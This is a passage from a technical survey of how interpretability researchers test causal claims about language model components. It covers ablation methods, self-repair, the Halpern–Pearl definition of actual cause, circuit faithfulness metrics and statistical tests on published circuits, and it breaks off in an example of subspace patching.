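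A's average effect can be the same in the OR and AND networks even though its PN and PS in one are the opposite of those in the other. If the input is 1 half the time, fixing A at 1 instead of 0 raises the average output from 1/2 to 1 in the OR network and from 0 to 1/2 in the AND network, an effect of 1/2 in both. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows that data usually give only upper and lower bounds on PN and PS unless we know or assume something about the functions that connect cause and effect. Interpretability researchers are in a better position because they can run the function on any input.

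Watson and colleagues argue that PN measures whether the absence of the cause is sufficient for the absence of the effect, not whether the cause is necessary. They imagine 100 loan applicants, half of whom have a degree. The bank approves 5 of the 50 with a degree and 10 of the 50 without. Since 40 of the 50 applicants without a degree are rejected, a measure based on the absence of a degree gives a necessity of 4/5. But most successful applicants have no degree, so Watson and colleagues prefer to measure necessity as the share of successes in which the factor is present, here 5/15, or 1/3.

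Their measure can also mislead when applied to components. In the OR network, A is 1 whenever the output is 1, so A gets the maximum necessity score of 1 even though removing it changes nothing. Researchers would first have to vary A and B independently, which lowers the score to 2/3. Pearl's formula already includes the intervention and is the safer default, but the loan example shows that a factor's absence can matter even if most instances of an outcome occur without it.

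### Estimands and the gap between evidence and claim

Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers specify three things. The *estimand* is the quantity that would answer the question if it could be computed exactly. For the claim about the head, it is the mean fall in the logit difference over every sentence the templates can generate, and an experiment on 1,000 of those sentences only estimates it. The *intervention class* is the set of manipulations the claim covers, which here includes mean ablation at the last word but not steering. The *equivalence class* contains all the hypotheses that the available tests can't tell apart. For example, "this head copies people's names" and "this head copies any proper noun" belong to the same class until someone tests sentences that contain city names.

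They also list seven ways in which claims commonly go beyond the evidence. (A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations.)

| Evidence | Claim that goes further | Why it doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit produces the behaviour | It is *the* circuit | Other circuits may produce the same outputs |
| A feature correlates with a concept | The feature mediates behaviour involving the concept | Something else may cause both |
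| A probe can read a concept from the activations | The model computes with the concept | The model may ignore this information |
| An effect appears on the tested prompts | The mechanism generalises | The effect may depend on the input |
| One direction best predicts a concept | The concept lies along that direction | It may span several dimensions, and other data may yield another direction |
| A component is sufficient | It is necessary | The behaviour may have other pathways |
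| A decomposition of the activations has low error | It recovers the true features | Other decompositions may fit equally well |

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the rung of each claim's method with the rung its wording implied. About half the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. Typical examples described patching results with the words "encodes" or "the circuit". This proportion reflects the field's vocabulary more than its mistakes, because specialists may use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can find the information. An outsider deciding whether to trust a safety monitor would probably take the word to mean more.

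### Auditing the assumptions

An experiment measures what changed after an intervention, but researchers need further assumptions to conclude that the change reveals the mechanism. Lin and Liu (2026) list three for activation patching: the chosen components account for every causal pathway, patching does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the score captures the property of interest. They use the term *validation metric substitution* for supporting a causal claim with a good result on some metric without stating such assumptions. One such metric is faithfulness, the share of the full model's score that a circuit recovers when everything outside it is ablated.

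Lin and Liu first audited ten prominent papers, using one coder. None had a section on its identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five papers substituted a metric for the assumptions and three did so partly. The other two kept the metric and the assumptions separate, and both were mainly about how such methods fail. Two coders then assessed 30 papers and found no dedicated section in any. They found substitution in 19 to 26 of the papers, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

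The second audit is weaker than it looks because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have found a section in the main text. They also agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed assumptions. The main evidence is therefore ten hand-picked papers, which show that the practice exists in prominent work but not how common it is. Some of the criticism may also be too harsh. Lin and Liu fault Wang and colleagues for not engaging with parallel pathways, but Joshi and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that such pathways exist.

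Lin and Liu want papers to state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, they want authors to test it, show how the results change if it fails, or specify what finding would count against it. They also want authors to discuss what they could still conclude if the assumptions were false.

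The best objection to requiring disclosure is that authors can comply without learning anything. Lin and Liu even supply templates to copy into a methods section, so authors could write that "patching does not activate parallel circuits" and carry on as before. Lan and colleagues, who also want better auditing, warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They prefer a public platform where researchers continuously post replications, failures and criticisms. Lin and Liu's own history of the field supports the objection. Their main example of a failed assumption is the belief, held by many researchers, that sparse autoencoders recover a model's true features. Patrick Leask and colleagues put features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and found that the smaller one had been missing about a third of them. This experiment, rather than a disclosure, showed that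 the assumption was doubtful.

Lin and Liu answer that reviewers should learn to tell substantive assumptions from boilerplate. Requiring authors to name a possible falsifier seems the most valuable part of their proposal, because it is hard to do without thinking. An author who writes "this would be false if heads outside the circuit contributed more after the ablation" tells readers which measurement to make.

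### Heads, neurons, features or directions

Heads and neurons are parts of the model's architecture, so naming one is enough to identify it. Learned features and directions also depend on how researchers found them, so a claim about a feature has to specify the sparse autoencoder it came from, and a claim about a direction has to specify the examples used to find it.

Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, citing a neuron in the image-recognition model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Much of the field turned to learned features as a result.

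In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a misreading. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron *poles* (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), the cat-and-car neuron turned out to respond to a V shape that cats and cars have in common. Cammarata thinks that neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things have usually started with one response and developed others from it during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

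The number of neurons with a single function depends on what counts as a single function and on whether weak activations are included. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the essay a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch.

Harder evidence came in November from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a model that sends each token to only a few of its many MLP blocks, or "experts". Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether that neuron would fire on a passage. This was an easy test, though, because the comparison was with random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated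 jobs.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" to the output in both cases, although its inputs alone would suggest two unrelated functions. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent something related to the fact.

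Even if each neuron is readable, there may be too many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These figures are for predicting text in general, and a single behaviour may need far fewer. Arora and colleagues' method for tracing circuits made of neurons makes it practical to look for the neurons behind a single behaviour.

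Learned features therefore no longer have a clear advantage over neurons, and neurons can be found without training a second network. But a readable unit is still only a candidate explanation. The Llama neuron that adds "John" has an obvious function, but it may have nothing to do with the model's answer to "When Mary and John went to the store". To find out, a researcher has to check whether the neuron fires on that sentence and how removing it affects the answer.

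## Testing whether the component is necessary

To test whether a behaviour depends on a component, a researcher:

1. chooses what to put in place of the component's activation;
2. ablates the component and measures how far the score falls;
3. ablates random components of the same type, in the same number, and compares the falls;
4. repeats the comparison on inputs that played no part in choosing the component.

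The random comparison matters because disabling any dozen neurons may do some damage. Li and Subramani match their random sets to the circuit's size, but a component's depth and the strength of its activations can also affect how much damage its removal does. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, drew random neurons from the same layers as the neurons under test, and also tried neurons with high activations but little estimated effect on the answer. Drawing many random sets is better than drawing one. If a researcher draws 99, a component no different from the random sets would have only a 1 in 100 chance of doing more damage than all of them.

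Testing a component on inputs that weren't used to select it guards against chance results. If a researcher ablates each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads in turn and picks the one whose ablation lowers performance most, part of that drop is probably due to chance. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, chose their heads on 1,000 sentences of the Mary-and-John kind and tested them on 2,000 new ones. Both sets came from the same 30 templates, so the new sentences could not show whether the result holds for other phrasings.

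In one of Yavuz's experiments, the small model Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Zero-ablating 12 selected neurons reduced the margin between the right and wrong options by 27%, while zero-ablating 12 random neurons made almost no difference. On ten new questions, zero-ablating the selected neurons reduced the margin by 24%. But the margin barely moved when Yavuz instead gave the same neurons their activations from other capital questions, so the zero-ablation results may not show that the neurons are necessary.

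### What each ablation tests

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 when a statement is true and 1 when it is false, and the model uses this difference to answer "True" or "False". The halfway value, 1.5, carries no information about the answer.

- *Mean ablation* over equal numbers of true and false statements sets the neuron to 1.5. It tests whether the model needs this activation to vary from one statement to the next.
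- *Resample ablation* gives the neuron the wrong signal if the replacement value comes from a statement with the opposite truth value, and otherwise changes nothing. It tests whether the answer follows the signal, and researchers have to average over several replacements.
- *Zero ablation* tests whether the model needs the neuron to be active at all.

Zero is a poor replacement value in this example because it lies outside the neuron's normal range. Zeroing the neuron produces the signal for "False" at three times its normal strength, whether the statement is true or false. A researcher who tested only true statements would therefore overestimate the neuron's importance, and one who tested only false statements might conclude that the model does better without it.

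Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe all three methods on one scale:

dose = (replacement − midpoint) / (normal value − midpoint)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes its signal, and −1 replaces the signal with the opposite one. Zeroing the neuron above gives a dose of −3 on the true statement and +3 on the false one. Mean ablation gives a dose of about 0 on average, but when the two normal values are close together, a small error in the midpoint produces a large dose. The researcher does not choose the dose with any of the three methods.

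Zero ablation can also mislead because of layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes its logits. Suppose a head contributes 0.4 to a logit of 5. If the divisor stayed the same, ablating the head would lower the logit to 4.6. But if removing the head's output also shrinks the stream by 10%, the divisor shrinks too, and the logit rises to 4.6 / 0.9, or about 5.1, even though the head's contribution was positive.

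Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, saw this happen with a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where no later component could have compensated for its removal. For another head in that layer, they looked at the 2% of tokens to which it contributed most. Zero ablation shrank the residual stream on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, or holding the LayerNorm divisor at its normal value during the test.

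The score may fall only because the ablation put the network into a state that no text would produce. Mean or resample ablation, using values from closely matched prompts, is the safer default, and a necessity claim is more convincing if it holds under both.

### The Hydra effect

A small drop in the score after a researcher ablates a component doesn't show that the component is unnecessary, because other parts of the model can make up for its loss. This is called *self-repair*. Wang and colleagues noticed it in GPT-2 small in 2022, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured it in a much larger model in *The Hydra Effect* (2023).

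They used a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball). For every layer they measured two quantities:

- The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed.
- The *total effect* is how far that logit falls when the researcher resample-ablates the layer (here with values from 15 other prompts) and later layers can respond.

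They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation should also disrupt later layers that use the missing output. In most layers and on most prompts, it was smaller. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. Compensation tracked the direct effect most closely at layer 23, where the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in compensation. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that contributes 2 logits lowers the answer's logit by only 0.6.

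Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup components result from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so favours networks with backups. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so its backups must have some other cause.

McGrath and colleagues studied whole layers of one model on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary text, and found self-repair in many later layers. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so that ablation improved the prediction. They roughly estimated that layer normalisation alone made up for 30% of a head's direct effect. They thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

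### Backups and counterweights

Some self-repair happens without another component taking over the ablated component's role. Suppose an early head adds 2 to the right answer's logit, and a later neuron responds to that head by subtracting 1.4. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.6.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair generally works this way. They had four models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried 53–57% of the total effect on the answer. They then weakened and reversed these neurons' signal in steps and measured the response of 81 later components. The contributions of 68 components changed roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of these rose as the signal fell. A backup that switches on when the signal disappears would have produced a jump. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 components *counterweights*.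 But their definition also covers a component that starts near zero and gradually takes over, so the linear responses are evidence against sudden backups but not gradual ones.

Components often oppose each other even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what layers wrote to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to partly oppose what the previous layer had written, and the correction was larger when the previous layer had contributed more. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2, which also shows self-repair, so the pattern can't be the only cause of self-repair.

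Results from Gupta and colleagues suggest that both kinds of response matter. When they ablated ten name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL, the model made up for 0.97 logits of the loss. Heads that normally suppress the right name contributed 0.32 logits by suppressing it less, and all the other heads and MLP layers together added a net 0.51. The rest came from layer normalisation.

They also compared six Pythia models trained on the same data. In each, they removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution from the heads that retrieve the right name. They then repeated the ablation with the main compensating heads frozen at their normal outputs.

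| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in score | Fall with compensating heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, removing these heads raised the score slightly, so by the ordinary test they were not necessary. Freezing the compensating heads shows that the removed heads did contribute to it. In the larger models, most of the damage showed in the output even without freezing.

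Freezing requires knowing which heads compensate, and no test of single components in the intact model can always find them. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component until someone removes the part it backs up. They therefore ablate each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. In GPT-2 small, removing three name-copying heads lowers a margin of 2.57 by only 0.28. The method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time in this case, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at a similar depth, the ranking did no better than chance, so the backups were responding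 specifically to the loss of the name-copying heads.

### When either cause would have been enough

Removing a cause does not always remove its effect. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Philosophers call this *preemption*.

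A dormant backup creates the same situation in a network. Suppose node A copies the input, node B turns on only if the input is 1 and A is 0, and the output is A OR B. On input 1, B stays off and A alone produces the output of 1. Ablating A turns B on, and the output stays at 1, so A fails the necessity test.

In *overdetermination*, by contrast, both causes act in full and either alone would have been enough. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, model a forest that burns if lightning strikes or an arsonist drops a match. This is the OR network described earlier, in which A and B both copy the input. If both happen, the forest would still have burned with only one of them, so a test that removes one cause at a time implies that neither caused the fire.

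### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl's remedy is to test a factor while holding other factors at chosen values, which they call a *contingency*. In the version they settled on in 2005, a factor's value is an *actual cause* of an outcome if:

1. the factor had that value and the outcome occurred;
2. under some contingency, changing the factor would have prevented the outcome;
3. with the factor unchanged, the outcome still occurs under that contingency, even if only part of the contingency holds or some of the remaining factors are put back to their actual values;
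4. if the cause consists of several factors, no smaller group of them would do.

When the input of the OR network is 1, A, B and the output are all 1. Under the contingency that B is 0, changing A from 1 to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, and leaving A at 1 keeps the output at 1. Since A is also a single factor, it meets every condition for being an actual cause of the output, and by symmetry so does B.

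The third condition excludes Billy's throw as a cause. His throw seems to qualify because, if Suzy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on it. But Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose that Suzy did not throw, the bottle stays intact even though Billy threw.

Halpern's simpler 2015 version drops the third condition and allows a contingency to hold other factors only at their actual values. Suzy's throw still counts as a cause, because the bottle survives if she doesn't throw and Billy's rock is held to its actual outcome of not hitting. In the OR network, however, B's actual value is 1, so holding it there keeps the output at 1 whatever happens to A. Each node is therefore only part of the cause, which is A and B together. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, reach the same conclusion about two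 arsonists when one match would have been enough.

These contingencies correspond to experiments that researchers can run. The table gives the output of the two networks on input 1.

| Intervention | Backup network | OR network |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate A | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate A, freeze B at its normal value | **0** | 1 |
| Ablate A and B | **0** | **0** |

Freezing B shows what A does in the backup network, because B's normal value is 0. Gupta and colleagues ran this experiment on the Pythia models. Freezing B doesn't help in the OR network, where the researcher has to ablate both nodes. McGrath and colleagues had already suggested that the theory of actual causation might settle whether the original layer or its replacement is responsible for an output.

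The definition repairs the necessity test but counts far too many things as causes. Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3.5, and a minor head contributes 0.1 of it. If we ablate other heads until the difference is 0.05, removing the minor head changes the answer to "John", so under this contingency the head is a cause of "Mary". The 2015 version has the same problem. If two other heads contribute 2 and 1.45, removing them leaves a difference of 0.05, and removing all three heads reverses the answer. Removing only two of the three would not reverse it, so the minor head is part of a cause.

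A researcher who is free to choose the contingency will nearly always find one that works. For any head in GPT-2 small there are 143 others, and about 10⁴³ ways to choose which of them to freeze. The researcher should therefore make the contingency part of the claim, like the score and the threshold, and fix it before running the test. Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) reports that the first version of the definition put too few limits on contingencies, and argues for also considering what is normal. For a network, this is a reason to prefer contingencies in which components take values they have on real text, such as a backup's near-zero output in an ordinary run.

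Whether a component counts as necessary also depends on how the researcher divides up the network, as Halpern and Pearl acknowledge. If A and B are two heads in the same layer, neither is necessary by itself, but the layer is. The behaviour can therefore depend entirely on that layer even when a study finds that no head is necessary.

### Necessary in a run, in a model, or in every model

"The head is necessary" can be a claim about one run, about one trained model, or about every model that shows the behaviour.

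Saying that the head was necessary in this run means that the model would not have preferred "Mary" on this prompt without it. This is a claim about a particular event, like the claim that one man's smoking caused his cancer, and the Halpern–Pearl definition applies to such claims. Self-repair varies so much from token to token that the result for one prompt is a poor guide to the result for the next.

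A necessity claim about this trained model means that, with these weights, ablating the head makes the behaviour fail across the stated inputs. Like the claim that smoking causes cancer, it is a general claim, and it allows for exceptions on single prompts. Testing it requires the whole procedure, including random comparisons and held-out inputs.

Ablations that disrupt the behaviour can't establish that a component is necessary in every model that shows it, because they test only the models that researchers have ablated. Different models often do the same task differently. Ahmad and colleagues found that one neuron carried about half of the true-or-false answer in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but that two neurons were needed to carry that much in each of the other three models. Even among the Pythia models, which share an architecture and training data, removing the name-retrieving heads damaged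 the score in the three largest but not in the three smallest. An ablation that leaves the behaviour intact can refute the claim, though, because the ablated network shows the behaviour without the component.

To support a claim about every model, we need an argument from the task and the architecture. In the running task, the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in who gives the drink, John or Mary. Both prompts end in "to" but have different correct answers, so information about the changed name has to reach the last position. In a standard transformer, only attention heads move information between positions. Any such transformer that answers both prompts correctly therefore needs at least one attention head, although we can't tell from this argument which one.

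## Testing whether the component is sufficient

Researchers call a component sufficient after any of three different tests:

- *Restoring*: they patch the component's clean activation into the corrupted run and check whether the behaviour returns.
- *Isolating*: they run the model on the clean prompt, ablate everything outside the circuit, and check whether the behaviour survives.
- *Steering*: they push the component's activation to a value of their choice and check whether the behaviour appears.

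A component can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a claim of sufficiency has to specify the test.

### Restoring a component

Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron's clean activation is enough to bring back "Prize", but only because the head had already copied "Nobel" in the clean run. If a researcher instead ablates everything except the neuron, including the head, "Nobel" never reaches the neuron and the model fails to predict "Prize".

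Restoring the head alone has no effect, because the neuron also depends on the word "Peace". In general, a restoring test can succeed when only a cross-section of the circuit is restored, and it tends to miss the earlier parts. The software library *reward-lens* (2026), which analyses models trained to score answers, recommends restoring for finding "which components alone flip the call". "Alone" is too strong, because a component that passes the test may still depend on other parts of the circuit.

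*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) adds that when researchers restore a whole circuit, the clean signal can continue through connections outside it. Ablating every connection outside the circuit prevents this.

### Eighteen neurons and one head

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (October 2026), Yao, Boguraev and colleagues ran a necessity test and a restoring test on the same components. They studied how the model Pythia-1B makes verbs agree with their subjects. The model should prefer "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet".

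Their score is the *agreement gap*, the mean logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the verb that fits the original sentence and that of the other verb. Over 192 pairs of sentences, the gap was +3.48 on the original sentences and −3.48 on their partners, which differ only in the number of the subject. They defined:

necessity = (original gap − gap after mean ablation) / original gap

sufficiency = (original gap − gap after swap) / (original gap − partner's gap)

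The swap replaces the components' activations with those from the partner sentence. A sufficiency of 100% means that the swap changes the model's preference as much as changing the sentence's subject does.

The circuit has 18 MLP neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons process the subject's number, the head carries it to the end of the phrase, and eight later neurons adjust the verbs' probabilities. Ablating the circuit lowered the gap to 0.76, so its necessity is (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48, or 78%. Swapping its activations lowered the gap to −2.29, so its sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / 6.96, or 83%. Yao and colleagues also tested the same head with all the MLP neurons in the layers and positions they were studying, about 6,000 times as many neurons as in the circuit. This larger set scored 83% for necessity and 88% for sufficiency.

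The head alone scored 67% and 68%. As with the "Prize" neuron, the head's swapped activation already contains what earlier neurons contributed, so the 83% does not show that 18 neurons and a head could compute agreement without the rest of the model. Yao and colleagues preferred the swap to isolating the circuit because "everything else" is hard to define, especially for a single component. They left the first MLP layer out of the comparison because ablating it damages the model too widely, and they acknowledge that a second head also carries some of the signal.

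The result held on sentence types not used to find the circuit, including 80 natural examples from Wikipedia, with necessity between 67% and 86% and sufficiency between 78% and 89%. It failed on sentences with an added adverb, and it holds only for the fully trained model. Early in training, the model made verbs agree correctly on 99.0% of pairs, compared with 94.8% at the end, but two other heads carried the signal.

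### Faithfulness

Researchers measure a circuit's *faithfulness* by isolating it:

faithfulness = circuit's score / full model's score

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the Mary-and-John task had a mean logit difference of 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model. Its faithfulness is 3.10 / 3.56, or 87%.

A model may still get a positive score when everything is ablated, and a circuit shouldn't get credit for that. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) therefore measures from the score of the empty circuit:

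faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

If the empty circuit scored 1.0 in the example above, faithfulness would be 2.10 / 2.56, or 82%. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) compares the probabilities that the circuit and the full model give to all possible next words, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Faithfulness is then 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's divergence from the full model to the empty circuit's divergence from it. This version penalises a circuit that gets the two names right but distorts the probabilities of other words.

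Faithfulness measured on logit differences can exceed 100%, because some components lower the score and a circuit that omits them can score higher than the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, or 348%. Such a circuit describes the model poorly, though it would suit someone who only wanted the components that raise the score.

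The benchmark *MIB* (2025) uses a separate measure for each of these two aims. Both measures cover circuits of many sizes, which avoids having to pick one. The first is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, where higher is better. The second is the area between that curve and 1, where zero is best. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.3 therefore scores better than one with 1.0 on the first measure but worse on the second.

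### Completeness and minimality

In the OR network, where nodes A and B both copy the input, node A is perfectly faithful by itself, but an explanation that mentions only A leaves out half of what the network does. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed two further criteria.

A circuit C is *complete* if it continues to behave like the full model M when the same parts are removed from both. Writing F for the mean score:

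| F(C without K) − F(M without K) | is small for every set K of parts of C

If C and K both contain only A, the circuit without K outputs 0, while the network without K still outputs 1 through B. The difference is 1, so the circuit is incomplete. Adding B to the circuit makes the difference 0 for every K.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, so Wang and colleagues could try only some of them. Random sets and sets containing all heads of one type gave small differences. But a search that built K one head at a time to maximise the difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's score, so the circuit is far from complete.

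A simpler circuit, which left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's logit, scored within 0.1 of the full model. This was closer than the 26-head circuit came, so the simpler circuit would be preferred on faithfulness alone. Testing with random sets of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete, although the targeted search found similarly large differences for both circuits.

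A circuit is *minimal* if every part v matters in at least one situation:

| F(C without K) − F(C without K and v) | is large for some set K of other parts of C

In the OR network, removing A from the circuit {A, B} doesn't change the output while B is still present. If B has already been removed, removing A changes the output from 1 to 0, so A belongs in the circuit. The set of components removed first, K (here {B}), is a contingency in Halpern and Pearl's sense. Being free to choose any K makes this test too easy to pass as well. Even so, some of the 26 heads changed the score by only about 1% of its original value.

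### One circuit, many scores

In 2024 Miller and colleagues showed that the 87% depended heavily on how researchers measured it. Wang and colleagues had mean-ablated whole heads, and at each head in the circuit had preserved only the token positions where it was supposed to act. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways:

- Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the median score to well over 100%. This is arguably the fairest test, because the original hypothesis specified connections.
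- Replacing activations with those from another prompt, instead of an average, lowered the score.
- Preserving the circuit's heads at every position, and not only where they were supposed to act, also lowered it.

Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the isolated circuit preferred the wrong name.

The circuit's score as a percentage of the full model's also depends on whether the scores are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit scores 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower figure on their data too.

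Scores also varied widely between sentences. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The extreme values are probably weak evidence about the circuit, since dividing by a full-model score near zero can produce them. The wide middle range is more worrying because it means a circuit can match the model on average without matching it on most sentences.

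Part of the disagreement exists because different ablations test different claims. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". The only information the program uses from one of the transformer's connections is the position of each character. Positions are the same in every input, so resample ablation preserves this information and makes the connection seem unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys it and makes the connection seem essential. Three automatic search methods based on resampling had seemed to miss part of the true circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once the researchers also used resampling to define the true circuit.

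The same applies to explaining why a model outputs "Mary". An explanation tested with zero ablation has to include the components that make the model output a name at all, while mean ablation over similar sentences preserves their contribution, so the explanation can leave them out. Researchers should choose between the two methods according to the contrast they want to explain. A difference between the results of mean and resample ablation over the same sentences is harder to justify, because both are supposed to remove the same information.

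More recent results are similarly sensitive to the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits containing 5% of GPT-2's connections. A circuit it found using sentences that name the right answer first had a faithfulness of −0.12 on sentences of that kind and 0.20 on sentences that name the right answer second.

### Hypothesis tests on six circuits

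A faithfulness of 87% is hard to interpret without knowing what other circuits would score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) develops statistical tests to address this problem and applies them to six published circuits. Two are from transformers compiled from known programs, one that reverses a sequence and one that computes the proportion of "x" characters. The other four, which researchers discovered in trained models, are for continuing repeated sequences (induction), the Mary-and-John task, naming a year later than a given one, and completing a Python function's documentation.

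They began with three strict tests:

- *Equivalence*: on a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as the other way round (within 10 percentage points of one half).
- *Independence*: after ablation of the circuit, the score of what remains should carry no information about the full model's score on the same input.
- *Minimality*: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers had added to it.

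| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: proportion of "x" | pass | pass | pass |
| Compiled: reversal | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Mary and John | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

The equivalence test is an odd measure of quality because it would fail a circuit that fell short of the model by 0.01 on every input, but pass one that was 3 too high on half the inputs and 3 too low on the rest. Passing any of the three tests means only that the test found no fault, and a faulty circuit is more likely to pass when there is little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

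The looser tests compare each circuit with random ones. The Mary-and-John and later-year circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the other two discovered circuits were more faithful than random ones containing 30%. All four are much better than chance, even though none passed every strict test. At least two could also be smaller, since removing about half of the connections in the later-year circuit, or a fifth of those in the Mary-and-John circuit, made little difference to faithfulness.

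A random circuit of the same size is a much easier baseline to beat. In one of Khadka's experiments, a circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" had 628 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections and a faithfulness of 0.997, while random circuits of that size scored 0.00. Nearly any circuit that performs some of the task would beat this baseline, so researchers should also report how large a random circuit must be to match the proposed circuit's faithfulness.

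### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

Patching can also succeed by making the model do something it does not normally do. The best-known case involves *subspace patching*, which changes an activation along only one direction:

new activation = old activation + (p′ − p) × direction

Here the direction has length 1, and p and p′ measure how far the old activation and the source activation extend along it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the problem with a network that copies a number x through three neurons:

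hidden activation = (x, 0, x)

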